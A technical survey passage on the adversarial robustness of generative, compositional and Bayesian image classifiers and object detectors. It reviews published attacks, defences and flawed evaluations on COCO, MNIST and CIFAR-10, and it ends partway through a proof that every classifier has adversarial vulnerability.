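On COCO, the mutually exclusive answers are whole sets of labels. Each of the 80 categories is either present or absent, which gives 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible sets. A computer that scored a billion sets a second would need about 38 million years for one image. Including positions adds far more possibilities, since a 640 × 480 image has about 24 billion possible boxes for each object.

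Most of these sets of categories never occur. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) reports an average of 2.9 objects per COCO image. But allowing at most three categories per image still leaves 85,401 sets, about 85 times the number of classes in ImageNet, where a diffusion classifier already takes minutes per image. This limit would also rule out the correct answer for any image with more than three categories.

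ABS learned a separate model for each digit, but COCO has too little data to do the same for each set of objects. Almost every possible set is missing from its 118,287 training images. The model would have to learn how a dog, a kite and a sink look together from images that show them separately. It would also need a realistic prior over sets, whereas an equal prior for each class does little harm on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

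As on ImageNet, the labels account for very little of the likelihood. Recording which of the 80 categories are present takes at most 80 bits, while the image takes about 2.8 million bits at 3 bits per value.

### Ways to make the problem smaller

The simplest solution is to treat the 80 categories as separate yes-or-no questions. For each one, a generative classifier would compare the likelihood of the image with and without that object, which takes only 160 likelihoods in total. This ignores the connections between categories. Jia and colleagues give the example of a computer mouse and a keyboard, which usually appear together. *Adversarial Learning of Label Dependency* (2018) found that modelling such connections improved labelling on COCO, although the gain was smaller for stronger networks.

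Asking about each object separately creates two further problems for a generative model. Most photographs contain no dog, so the likelihood of an image given "no dog" is hard to model. The same evidence can also count twice. Brown fur may make both "dog" and "bear" more likely, but in a joint model, once a dog explains the fur, a bear is no longer needed to explain it.

Another option is to cut the image into regions and classify each as one of the 80 categories or as background. Each region then has one label, but the classifier can't use the surrounding scene, and overlapping objects can share a region. If an ordinary network chooses the regions, an attacker can also target that network instead of the generative classifier.

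The background class could be a weak point too, because it must cover everything that isn't one of the 80 categories. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found that attacks on adversarially trained detectors mainly caused missed objects and confusion between objects and background.

A third possibility is to search over descriptions of the whole scene. The program could start with an empty scene, add whichever object most improves the likelihood, and stop when no addition helps. This is closest to the original argument for generative classifiers, since the description must account for the whole image. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* reports that diffusion classifiers are much better than competing discriminative methods at compositional reasoning, which is encouraging here.

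However, the search may miss the best description, and an attacker might only need to mislead an early step of the search. ABS searched over only eight numbers per digit, while a scene description has a category and a position for every object.

Some models try to represent each object separately, which could make such a search easier. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* states the hypothesis that an unusual change to one object leaves the representations of the others unaffected. Even if this is true, it offers little protection against an ℓ∞ attack, which can change every object at once.

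### Related methods on COCO

Several methods combine some of these ideas but do not test a generative classifier. *BayesOD* (2019) is a Bayesian object detector designed to estimate uncertainty, not to resist attacks. *Diverse and Tailored Image Generation for Zero-shot Multi-label Classification* (2024) uses a diffusion model for COCO, but only to make training images for a separate classifier.

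Diffusion models can also clean an image before it reaches an ordinary detector. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) does this to defend against adversarial patches, which are small areas that an attacker may change completely. A diffusion model redraws the image in two passes, each covering alternate squares of a checkerboard. The program then finds the areas that changed most and replaces only those. This is purification, so the detections still come from the ordinary detector.

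MultiGuard extends randomized smoothing to sets of labels, which gives a guarantee for the labels in a COCO image but not for the positions of objects. An ordinary multi-label network predicts three categories for each of 1,000 noisy copies of the image, and MultiGuard returns the ten categories predicted most often. MultiGuard guarantees that at least a certain number of the correct labels stay among those ten under any attack within a given ℓ2 distance.

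Considering the correct labels together gives a stronger guarantee, because removing two labels is harder for an attacker than removing either one. On PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 categories, MultiGuard guaranteed an average of 66.4% of the correct labels at a radius of 0.5, compared with 51.6% for an earlier method that treated each label separately. But MultiGuard always returns a fixed number of labels. COCO images contain an average of 2.9 objects, so if it returns ten labels, at least seven will be wrong on average even without an attack. MultiGuard's underlying network is discriminative, so the result is not evidence for generative classifiers.

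### Compositional networks and partly hidden vehicles

The compositional network in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) is the generative classifier that comes closest to a COCO test. It recognises an object from its parts and can ignore parts hidden behind something else.

The network first passes the image through VGG16, which produces a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small area of the image. Similar vectors form clusters, and many clusters correspond to recognisable parts such as tyres. For each class, the generative model learns which clusters are likely at each position. Each class has four versions of the model to cover different viewpoints.

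A separate occluder model describes features from random images that contain none of the objects. At each position, the classifier uses whichever explanation fits better:

score(y) = max over viewpoints m of Σ max(E(p, y, m), O(p))

The sum runs over positions p. E measures how well the features there fit class y from viewpoint m, and O measures how well they fit an occluder. If a post hides a car door, the features at that position match a car poorly, but the occluder model limits how much they can lower the car's score, so the features from the rest of the car can still determine the label.

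Kortylewski and colleagues tested this on vehicles cut out of COCO photographs, so each test image had one main object and one correct label. The networks in the table trained only on unobstructed vehicles, except those listed as trained with pasted occluders.

| Share of vehicle hidden | 0% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 2,036 | 768 | 306 | 73 |
| VGG16 | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
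| Compositional network | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| VGG16, pasted occluders | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| Compositional network, pasted occluders | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

When neither network has trained on partly hidden vehicles, the compositional network is clearly better at recognising them. Training with pasted occluders narrows the gap. On the most obstructed vehicles, it falls from 23 percentage points to about ten. The remaining difference is seven images out of 73, which could be due to chance.

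In a longer paper with the same main title, Kortylewski (2020) extended the tests to objects other than vehicles and hid parts of them behind objects from COCO photographs. None of these obstructions is an attack, because nobody chose them to fool the classifier.

### Patches placed by an attacker

*Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested compositional networks against adversarial patches, using PASCAL3D+, a dataset of everyday objects, and German traffic signs rather than COCO. Neither of the two attacks had access to the network's gradients. One used reinforcement learning to choose the patch's texture and position, and the other, Sparse-RS, used random search.

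The table gives results on PASCAL3D+ with patches covering up to 10% of the image. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | One texture patch | Four texture patches | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG16 trained on patches | 96.0% | 34.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| Compositional network | 98.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% | 18.0% |

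These are strong results for a network that never trained on patches. The attack sometimes pasted in wheels, which the network treated as occluders. The advantage shrinks with harder attacks. Eight patches fooled the compositional network on 49.2% of images, and a patch covering half the image fooled it on 71.8%.

The compositional network was much less accurate on traffic signs, where speed limit signs differ only in their digits. Its clean accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 95.2% for VGG16. Fine-tuning the parts, and using the compositional network only when an ordinary network had low confidence, raised clean accuracy to 93.0%. But texture patch attacks then succeeded 64.4% of the time, up from 23.7%.

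The results probably don't carry over to small changes across the whole image. The occluder model works because a patch leaves most positions untouched, while an ℓ∞ attack can change the features at every position. The compositional network also depends on VGG16 features, as did the CIFAR-10 version of Deep Bayes, which Tramèr and colleagues broke. Neither paper on compositional networks reports an ℓ∞ attack.

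### Detectors built on diffusion features

*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* tested both classifiers and PASCAL VOC object detectors on frozen diffusion features. Unlike the classifiers, the detectors use features from several layers of the diffusion network, which small trainable layers adapt for an ordinary detection head. The diffusion model only supplies features and is not used to compare the likelihoods of different answers.

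The table gives mean AP on clean images and under attacks on the labels, the box positions, and both together. At a higher noise step, the detector first adds more noise to the image.

| Trainable layers | Noise step | Clean | Labels | Positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 60 | 59.2% | 36.5% | 43.6% | 39.9% |
| Convolution | 90 | 55.4% | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.1% |
| Attention | 60 | 59.3% | 33.7% | 36.4% | 33.2% |
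| Attention | 90 | 58.5% | 28.1% | 30.6% | 25.6% |
| Attention, adversarially trained | 90 | 57.0% | 57.2% | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The last row is suspicious because the detector scores slightly higher under the label attack than on clean images, and an attack that works should lower the score. The paper also reports identical results in all four columns for the convolution and attention versions at step 120, which is probably a copying error.

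The attack settings have a more basic problem. They come from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), which introduced a defence called RobustDet and claimed an AP50 of 41.5% for it under the label attack. Li, Chen and Hu attacked the released model again with the same limit of 8/255, changing only PGD's step size. Its AP50 fell to 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for an undefended detector of the same type.

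The earlier evaluations used steps as large as the perturbation limit. Starting from the original image, such an attack can change a pixel value only by −8, 0 or 8, so it can't make fine adjustments. Li, Chen and Hu used steps a quarter of that size. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the diffusion detectors, so those detectors' scores are weak evidence of robustness.

### Adversarial training on COCO

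Li, Chen and Hu also provide the best baseline for a future generative detector. They started with a backbone (the part of the detector that extracts features) adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained the whole detector on adversarial COCO images. Earlier work had usually started with a backbone without adversarial training.

The table gives AP50 on clean images and under a 20-step label attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The three detectors find objects in quite different ways.

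| Training | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% / 0.1% | 60.9% / 1.4% | 61.9% / 0.2% |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2% / 18.6% | 35.6% / 17.7% | 44.8% / 18.4% |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3% / 25.5% | 46.6% / 25.2% | 49.1% / 27.7% |
| Same, newer backbone | 55.4% / 32.4% | 53.8% / 31.7% | 52.0% / 32.0% |
| Same, with more layers in the backbone | 56.5% / 33.3% | 55.0% / 33.3% | 53.0% / 32.8% |

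Detectors with the same backbone are similarly robust, so robustness seems to depend more on the features than on how the detector uses them. A generative detector built on an ordinary backbone might therefore inherit the backbone's weaknesses.

Even the best of these detectors lose about 40% of their AP50 under attack. On the stricter main COCO metric, the three detectors in the last row score about 20% under attack, and only 7% to 9% on small objects. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), an early study of adversarial training for detectors, also named small objects as a difficult case.

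These scores are less certain than those for ImageNet classifiers. Li, Chen and Hu didn't use AutoAttack, because it is slow on detectors and parts of it work only for classification. New attacks also continue to appear, such as the one in *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which directly disrupts the attention maps that detectors like DN-DETR use to relate parts of an image.

Protection also depends on the threat model. *PBCAT* (2025) trained an FCOS detector on COCO images with both adversarial patches and smaller adversarial changes. The detector reached 58.0% AP50 under a patch attack on the Inria dataset, 28 points higher than a detector trained only against ℓ∞ changes.

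Lébé and colleagues tried to make the detector itself robust by limiting how strongly most of its layers can respond to a change in the image. Combined with adversarial training, this improved AP50 on PASCAL VOC by up to 15 points under attacks not used in training. The method provides no formal guarantee of robustness. They explain that such guarantees are difficult for detectors because a detector must also adjust boxes, match them to objects and remove duplicates.

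## Bayesian regression and Bayesian neural networks

A classifier can also be Bayesian by averaging over many plausible models instead of modelling images. Linear regression is the simplest case because we can calculate the average exactly and see how averaging affects an attack.

### Linear regression on class labels

Regression predicts numbers, but it can classify if each class gets a number, such as +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". The model assumes that the label of an image x is w · x plus random noise of variance s², where w is a list of weights, one per pixel value. Before any data come in, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If X holds the training images, one per row, and y holds their labels, the posterior for the weights is also normal, with

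mean μ = (XᵀX + (s²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

covariance Σ = s² (XᵀX + (s²/τ²) I)⁻¹

The prediction for a new image then has

mean m(x) = μ · x

variance v(x) = s² + xᵀΣx

The formula for μ is also the solution to ridge regression, which picks the single set of weights that minimises the squared error plus a penalty of (s²/τ²)‖w‖². So the average over infinitely many models makes the same predictions as a single non-Bayesian model, and an attacker can shift those predictions just as far. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, so small changes to the inputs add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, these changes can shift the prediction by up to ε‖μ‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

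A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If a linear model gives each one a weight of size 0.01, a perturbation of ε = 8/255 can shift the prediction by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. That would lower the prediction for a cat image from 0.9 to −0.06, and the model would classify it as a dog.

Bayesian regression gives a predictive variance, which ridge regression lacks and which might at least reveal the attack. If the attacker moves the image a distance t in some direction, the predictive mean shifts by t times the posterior mean of the weight along that direction. Uncertainty about that weight contributes a standard deviation of t times the weight's posterior standard deviation, and a cross term can raise or lower the variance. Whether the variance reveals the attack therefore depends on how well the data have determined the weights that the attacker uses.

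Suppose a regression weight is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a change to the input shifts the prediction by 1. If the weight's posterior standard deviation is 0.05, the standard deviation of the prediction rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. If the weight's posterior standard deviation is 1, that of the prediction rises to 2.06, and the system can decline to answer.

In practice, this uncertainty gives little warning of an attack. The weights are most uncertain in directions in which the training images never vary, such as a corner pixel that is always black. But the mean weight in those directions is zero, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the image along them. In the directions that do affect the prediction, the uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows while the weights settle at fixed values, so more data make the warning weaker.

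Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attack a small Bayesian linear regression with two inputs, true weights of −1 and 2, a noise variance of 1 and 700 training points. The attacker wants a predicted mean of 3. Starting from the point (0, 0), where the predicted mean is 0, the attacker has to move the input a distance of about 1.34. This raises the predictive variance from 1 to about 1.003.

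Arce and colleagues also give attacks for Bayesian models without exact formulas, including neural networks. One attack moves any average the model computes, such as its mean prediction, towards a chosen value. In the other, the attacker picks a target distribution and changes the input until the model's predictive distribution resembles it, so the attacker can aim for a wrong answer with a small variance. Both attacks need only samples from the model. They report that the attacks on uncertainty were especially effective.

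### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution on functions directly, without weights. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how closely the function's values at two images should agree. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ² )

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the agreement fades with distance. The mean and variance of the function at a new image are

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

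v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each training image, and the matrix K contains the kernel values between every pair of training images. The kernel τ² x · x′ gives linear regression again.

With the exponential kernel, the variance rises to its maximum of 1 far from all training images, as people hope it will in a Bayesian classifier, but an adversarial example may not be that far away. Suppose the length scale ℓ is 10, with a single training image and no noise. The variance at distance r is then 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²). An altered copy of the training image at a distance of 1.74, the most that an 8/255 limit allows on CIFAR-10, has a variance of 0.03. An unaltered new photograph at a distance of 10 has a variance of 0.63. A variance threshold low enough to reject the altered copy would also reject the new photograph. A shorter length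 scale makes the variance more sensitive to small changes, but it also gives almost every new photograph a high variance.

A smooth kernel limits how fast the mean can change, which makes guarantees possible. Cardelli and colleagues derived some in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2019), and Patane and colleagues continued this work in 2022. However, Feng and colleagues credit Grosse and colleagues (2018) with the first successful attack on Bayesian detection of adversarial examples. The attack manipulated both the labels and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier.

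Gaussian processes are also a poor fit for photographs. Exact inference works for regression on small datasets, but classification requires approximations. A trained network usually has to extract features from the images first, and Feng and colleagues note that even then Gaussian processes perform worse than neural networks. An attacker could also target the feature extractor, as with the version of Deep Bayes that used VGG16 features.

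### Two arguments for robust Bayesian networks

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) sets out two conditions under which a classifier would have no adversarial examples. In outline, the model's predictions must stay the same under every transformation that leaves the data distribution unchanged, such as a slight shift of the picture. The model must also be uncertain about any input that isn't close to a training image or a transformed copy of one. It can then be confident only near an image with a known label, where it predicts that label. The system can reject all other inputs because the model's confidence on them is low.

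The conclusion follows, but the conditions are very demanding. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) object in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that nobody knows how to check the conditions, because this would require showing that the network respects all the symmetries of the data. The uncertainty condition also raises the same problem as the Gaussian process, because the model has to be confident about new photographs but uncertain about altered ones, which may be closer to the training data.

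Carbone and colleagues make a different argument, about gradients. They prove that the average gradient of the loss over a Bayesian network's posterior is zero in an idealised limit, so an attacker has no direction to follow. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- **The images lie on a smooth surface.** This surface, the data manifold, has fewer dimensions than there are pixel values, so most small changes lead off it.
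- **The network fits the whole surface perfectly.** This requires unlimited training data, a network of unlimited width and complete training. The loss is then zero everywhere on the surface, so any remaining gradient points straight off it.
- **The prior is uninformative.** Networks that agree on the surface fit the data equally well. With no preference in the prior, they also get equal posterior probability.
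- **The average is over the exact posterior.** An approximation might leave out some of these networks.

For any network whose loss rises in one direction off the surface, there is then an equally probable network whose loss falls at the same rate in that direction. A network of unlimited width can represent both, because adding a small bump to the function near the image need not change it on the surface. The two gradients cancel when averaged.

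None of these assumptions holds exactly. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never reach the limit and that there is no rigorous test of how close they are. Practical priors also favour some networks over others. According to Feng and colleagues, Blaas and Roberts (2021) found that narrow priors made a small network more robust but unable to fit the data, while wide priors let it fit the data but made it less robust.

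Even in the limit, a zero gradient at the original image doesn't mean that the prediction is stable around it. Suppose h is the distance off the surface, and half the networks give the correct class a logit of 4 + 10h − 100h² while the other half give it 4 − 10h − 100h². At h = 0 every network gives the correct class a probability of 98%, and the gradients cancel. At h = 0.3 the logits are −2 and −8, and the average probability is 6%. PGD would get stuck if it started exactly at the original image, but it could succeed from a random point nearby, as could an attack that doesn't use gradients. Unless the average prediction is also stable away from the surface, the theorem describes a form of gradient masking.

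### The experiments behind the theorem

Carbone and colleagues tested fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format. They sampled some networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate practical method, and approximated the posterior of others with variational inference. On 1,000 test images from each dataset, the average gradients shrank as they added more samples, and settled near zero with about 100.

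They then attacked 500 images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, a third of the usual limit for MNIST, using gradients averaged over 250 sampled networks. For comparison, they also randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

| Dataset and method | Random changes | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
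| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this to confirm that vanishing gradients make gradient-based attacks ineffective, but Athalye and colleagues list the same pattern as a sign of a faulty attack. If random changes fool the HMC network on 15% of MNIST images, adversarial examples exist within the limit and PGD failed to find them.

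In a larger comparison of more than 1,000 network designs, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to the one-step attack, although more accurate networks are usually less robust. The networks with variational inference didn't clearly show this correlation. But if the attack was faulty, we can't learn much from the correlation either.

### What Feng and colleagues found in the code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code of four papers that claimed Bayesian neural networks were robust, including Carbone and colleagues' paper, and found errors in all four.

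All four applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and standard attack software expects logits and applies it automatically. But a Bayesian neural network has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. A second softmax makes the probabilities much more even, which distorts the loss the attack uses. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% for one class becomes 23%, with about 8.5% for each of the others.

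Carbone and colleagues had also averaged the individual networks' gradients, but the attack should have used the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction. Their networks had such large logits that many of the individual gradients rounded to zero. Feng and colleagues fixed the softmax error, divided the logits by 100 during the attack, and tested the resulting images on the original networks. Accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step PGD attack fell to 2.19% for HMC and 0.07% for variational inference.

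This test apparently used a limit of 0.3 instead of the original 0.1, so part of the drop must come from the larger limit. Fashion-MNIST gives a better comparison, because Feng and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 for it in their own experiments. Their HMC network kept 6.73% accuracy, while Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6%. The difference in network design is unlikely to explain such a gap.

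Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a form of regularisation to make Bayesian networks robust. Their code attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average. It also used a PGD step size of 10,000, although a step should normally be smaller than the limit on the total change. Fixing these errors reduced accuracy on MNIST at the standard limit of 0.3 from an already low 3.64% to 0.04%.

In a separate 2018 paper, Smith and Gal reported that uncertainty could expose adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. They used ResNet-50, a large network, and included pictures with random noise for comparison. A coding error clipped the noisy pictures from a range of 0–255 to 0–1, which made them nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty. The network also processed clean, noisy and adversarial pictures in separate batches with a setting meant for training, so each batch's statistics could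 reveal which kind of picture it contained. After corrections, detection was no better than chance.

Feng and colleagues argue that the reported results came from errors in the attacks, not from the vanishing gradients the theorem describes. They don't dispute the theorem itself.

### New tests of label prediction

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four kinds of Bayesian inference:

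- HMC treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a number of small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run.
- Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own normal distribution and adjusts the means and widths to fit the posterior as closely as possible. It ignores correlations between weights.
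- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at prediction time and averages the results.
- Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the network's outputs, where the mean-field method fits one over its weights. It gives some of the best uncertainty estimates among the approximate methods.

The attacker knew everything about the model. Each of the 40 PGD steps used the average prediction of ten sampled networks. The final prediction was averaged over 100 sampled networks. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD, for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

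| Inference | MNIST, limit 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, limit 0.1 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% / 0.57% | 92.33% / 6.73% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% / 0.52% | 93.04% / 5.37% | 94.12% / 4.23% |
| Mean-field variational | 99.21% / 0.64% | 92.58% / 5.50% | 94.75% / 5.25% |
| Function-space variational | 99.27% / 0.60% | 92.58% / 5.45% | 93.48% / 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% / 1.10% | 92.27% / 8.02% | 93.46% / 4.74% |

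Every accuracy under attack is below the 10% that random guessing would achieve, and the ordinary network does slightly better than the Bayesian ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. At smaller limits, robustness varied a lot with the training settings, but the Bayesian networks again had no marked advantage. (The paper's appendix gives the clean accuracy of the HMC network on MNIST as about 96%, which doesn't match the 99.26% in its main results. This hardly matters when the accuracy under attack is below 1%.)

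### Detection by uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network could still be useful if it were uncertain about the images that fool it. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected those with the most uncertain predictions first. They measured accuracy on the remaining images at every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results.

If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, because it discards all the attacked images before any clean ones. Random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that discards the clean images first scores 12.5%.

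The two attacks were plain PGD, which is designed only to change the label, and a version called PGD+, which takes 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the uncertainty. The table gives the score under each attack.

| Inference | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% / 60.2% | 47.7% / 41.3% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% / 27.3% | 31.9% / 28.9% | 22.9% / 19.7% |
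| Mean-field variational | 35.3% / 20.3% | 30.7% / 24.9% | 19.8% / 19.9% |
| Function-space variational | 38.8% / 17.5% | 30.9% / 24.2% | 20.8% / 20.1% |

The approximate methods assign lower uncertainty to attacked images than to clean ones, even under plain PGD, so their uncertainty is misleading as a detector. An attack that keeps raising the loss pushes the network towards high confidence in a wrong label. The sampled networks agree about the attacked images, whereas the original hope was that they would disagree.

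The paper describes all the methods as failing, but HMC is a partial exception because it stays above 50% on MNIST under both attacks. Its scores on Fashion-MNIST fall below 50% but are still higher than those of the approximate methods. More accurate inference therefore seems to give better detection, though a stronger attack on the uncertainty might remove this advantage.

A more established use of Bayesian neural networks is recognising unfamiliar kinds of images, such as clothing shown to a network trained on digits. Feng and colleagues attacked only the unfamiliar images, to make the network more certain about them. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the score for function-space inference fell from 80.5% to 15.2%. After the attack, the system rejected the CIFAR-10 photographs and kept the house numbers.

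### Putting the attacker into the model

Nobody seems to have directly rebutted these results. More recent work has accepted that Bayesian networks need a defence and tried to build one. Adversarial training is the obvious candidate, but Feng and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to combine it with Bayesian networks were not proper Bayesian inference, because replacing the training images with attacked ones changes the data that the posterior depends on. The result therefore no longer approximates the posterior of the original model.

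*A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) addresses this by making the attacker part of the model. It describes the attacker by a distribution p(x′|x, θ), the probability of each altered image x′ given the clean image x and the weights θ. In the main version for images, the attacker only adds some noise 40% of the time. The rest of the time it uses one of three one-step attacks, again with noise.

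One defence builds this into training. The likelihood of each training label becomes an average over what the attacker might have done:

r(y|x) = average of p(y|x′, θ) over x′ drawn from p(x′|x, θ)

The posterior then gives higher probability to weights that predict the label well across many possible attacks. The method becomes the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues if the attacker always makes the worst possible change, the prior is flat, and we keep only the most probable weights.

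The other defence leaves training unchanged and works backwards from a suspicious image to the clean image it may have come from. In principle this requires a model of all images, but Arce and colleagues use stored training images instead:

p(y|x′) ∝ Σ p(x′|xᵢ, θ) p(y|xᵢ, θ)

The sum runs over the stored images xᵢ, and images that the attacker could plausibly have turned into x′ count the most. The full formula also averages over sampled weights. The general method reduces to randomized smoothing if the attacker only adds Gaussian noise, all clean images are equally likely in advance, and the weights are fixed.

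The table gives results on MNIST with an ℓ2 limit of 2.0. PGD runs for 50 steps here, and PGD+ splits them equally between changing the label and changing the uncertainty.

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, no defence | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| Training on a learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 83% |
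| Working back to the clean image | 89% | 81% | 84% |

The defended networks are clearly better than the undefended one, but the comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. The 14% for adversarial training came from training against a one-step attack, which Mądry and colleagues had already found gives no robustness to PGD at large limits. Training against a multi-step attack reached only 15%, which is surprisingly low. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, adversarial training failed to converge and classified only 41% of clean images correctly, but the paper calls this set-up unoptimised.

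The paper's other CIFAR-10 results, for a smaller network, also raise doubts about the attack. Under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 2, accuracy was 79% after training on the mixture and 73% after adversarial training, but the undefended network still kept 44%. That limit allows every change that the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 does, and changes within the ℓ∞ limit reduced the undefended networks of Feng and colleagues to about 5%. Either the attack was weak or the limit applied to rescaled pixel values, which would make it smaller than 2 on the original scale.

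It is also unclear how much the Bayesian part contributes. Both training-time defences learn from attacked images, as ordinary adversarial training does. In the paper's ablation, adding noise to one-step attacks made a large difference on its own. This supports training on varied attacks more than averaging over weights.

Working back to the clean image is the more distinctive idea, but it is slow. On MNIST, it took about 2.5 seconds per image with only 100 stored images and five sampled networks, while an ordinary Bayesian prediction took 1.6 milliseconds. The small number of stored images may also help explain the loss of clean accuracy. Arce and colleagues note that this method is even harder to use against iterative attacks such as PGD, because the probability p(x′|x, θ) then has no formula.

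### The cost of sampling at ImageNet scale

HMC needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set at every small step, whereas ordinary training uses a small batch. Feng and colleagues say that this limits HMC in practice to networks with a few hundred thousand weights, and that larger ones require a supercomputer. Their own HMC network had 100,000 weights. Carbone and colleagues used HMC on a network with about 1.8 million, but on small greyscale images. Both networks are much smaller than ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights.

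For MNIST, Feng and colleagues discarded 100 samples while the method settled down and kept another 100. Each sample took 20 steps, so the total was 4,000 passes over 10,000 training images. The same number of passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 5 billion gradient computations, more than 40 times as many as a typical training run of 90 passes.

That would take a lot of computation but is possible. The bigger problem is that 4,000 steps would almost certainly be too few. Each step has to be short because the data determine some directions in weight space precisely, and the posterior narrows along these directions as the dataset grows. But the sampler also has to travel far along the directions that the data leave undetermined, or all its samples will be similar networks. The theorem of Carbone and colleagues depends on those undetermined directions, since the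 networks with opposite gradients agree on the data and differ only away from it.

Approximate methods are less demanding but less accurate. Mean-field variational inference can train on small batches and stores about two numbers per weight, which would be manageable for ResNet-50. Monte Carlo dropout requires almost no change to an ordinary network. But neither method is guaranteed to reach the true posterior, and both tend to produce variations on a single trained network, which probably share most of its weaknesses. Smith and Gal used dropout in a network the size of ResNet-50 to classify cats and dogs, but a stronger attack by Feng and colleagues cut its accuracy to 2%.

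Reducing the compute needed for sampling probably wouldn't by itself make the predicted labels robust, because HMC failed on MNIST, where it is most practical. It is less clear whether this would improve detection, since HMC did better there than the approximations. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger networks sampled with HMC would be robust.

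## Limits that apply even to an ideal classifier

Most of the failures so far could be due to a poor model of the images. A Bayes-optimal classifier, by contrast, knows the true p(x|y) and picks the most probable class, so no other classifier makes fewer errors on natural images. But natural images can still lie close to the boundaries between classes, and a low error rate doesn't constrain how the classifier labels inputs that never occur naturally. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) assumes that every input has one true label. Under this assumption, a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover all possible inputs, but it can have them if the data leave gaps, as photographs do.

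### Smooth generators and nearby boundaries

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a limit that holds for every classifier if the images come from a smooth generator. The generator g turns a latent code z, a list of d independent standard normal numbers, into an image g(z). It is smooth if a small change to the code makes only a small change to the image.

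Suppose a classifier divides the images into two equally common classes, A and B. Each latent code produces one image, so the classifier also divides the latent space into two sets, each with probability ½. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Add to set B every code within distance η of it. A result called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all sets with the same probability, the one that grows least is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.
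2. A half-space with probability ½, such as all codes with a first number below 0, grows to all codes with a first number below η. Its probability rises to Φ(η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The enlarged B therefore has a probability of at least Φ(η).
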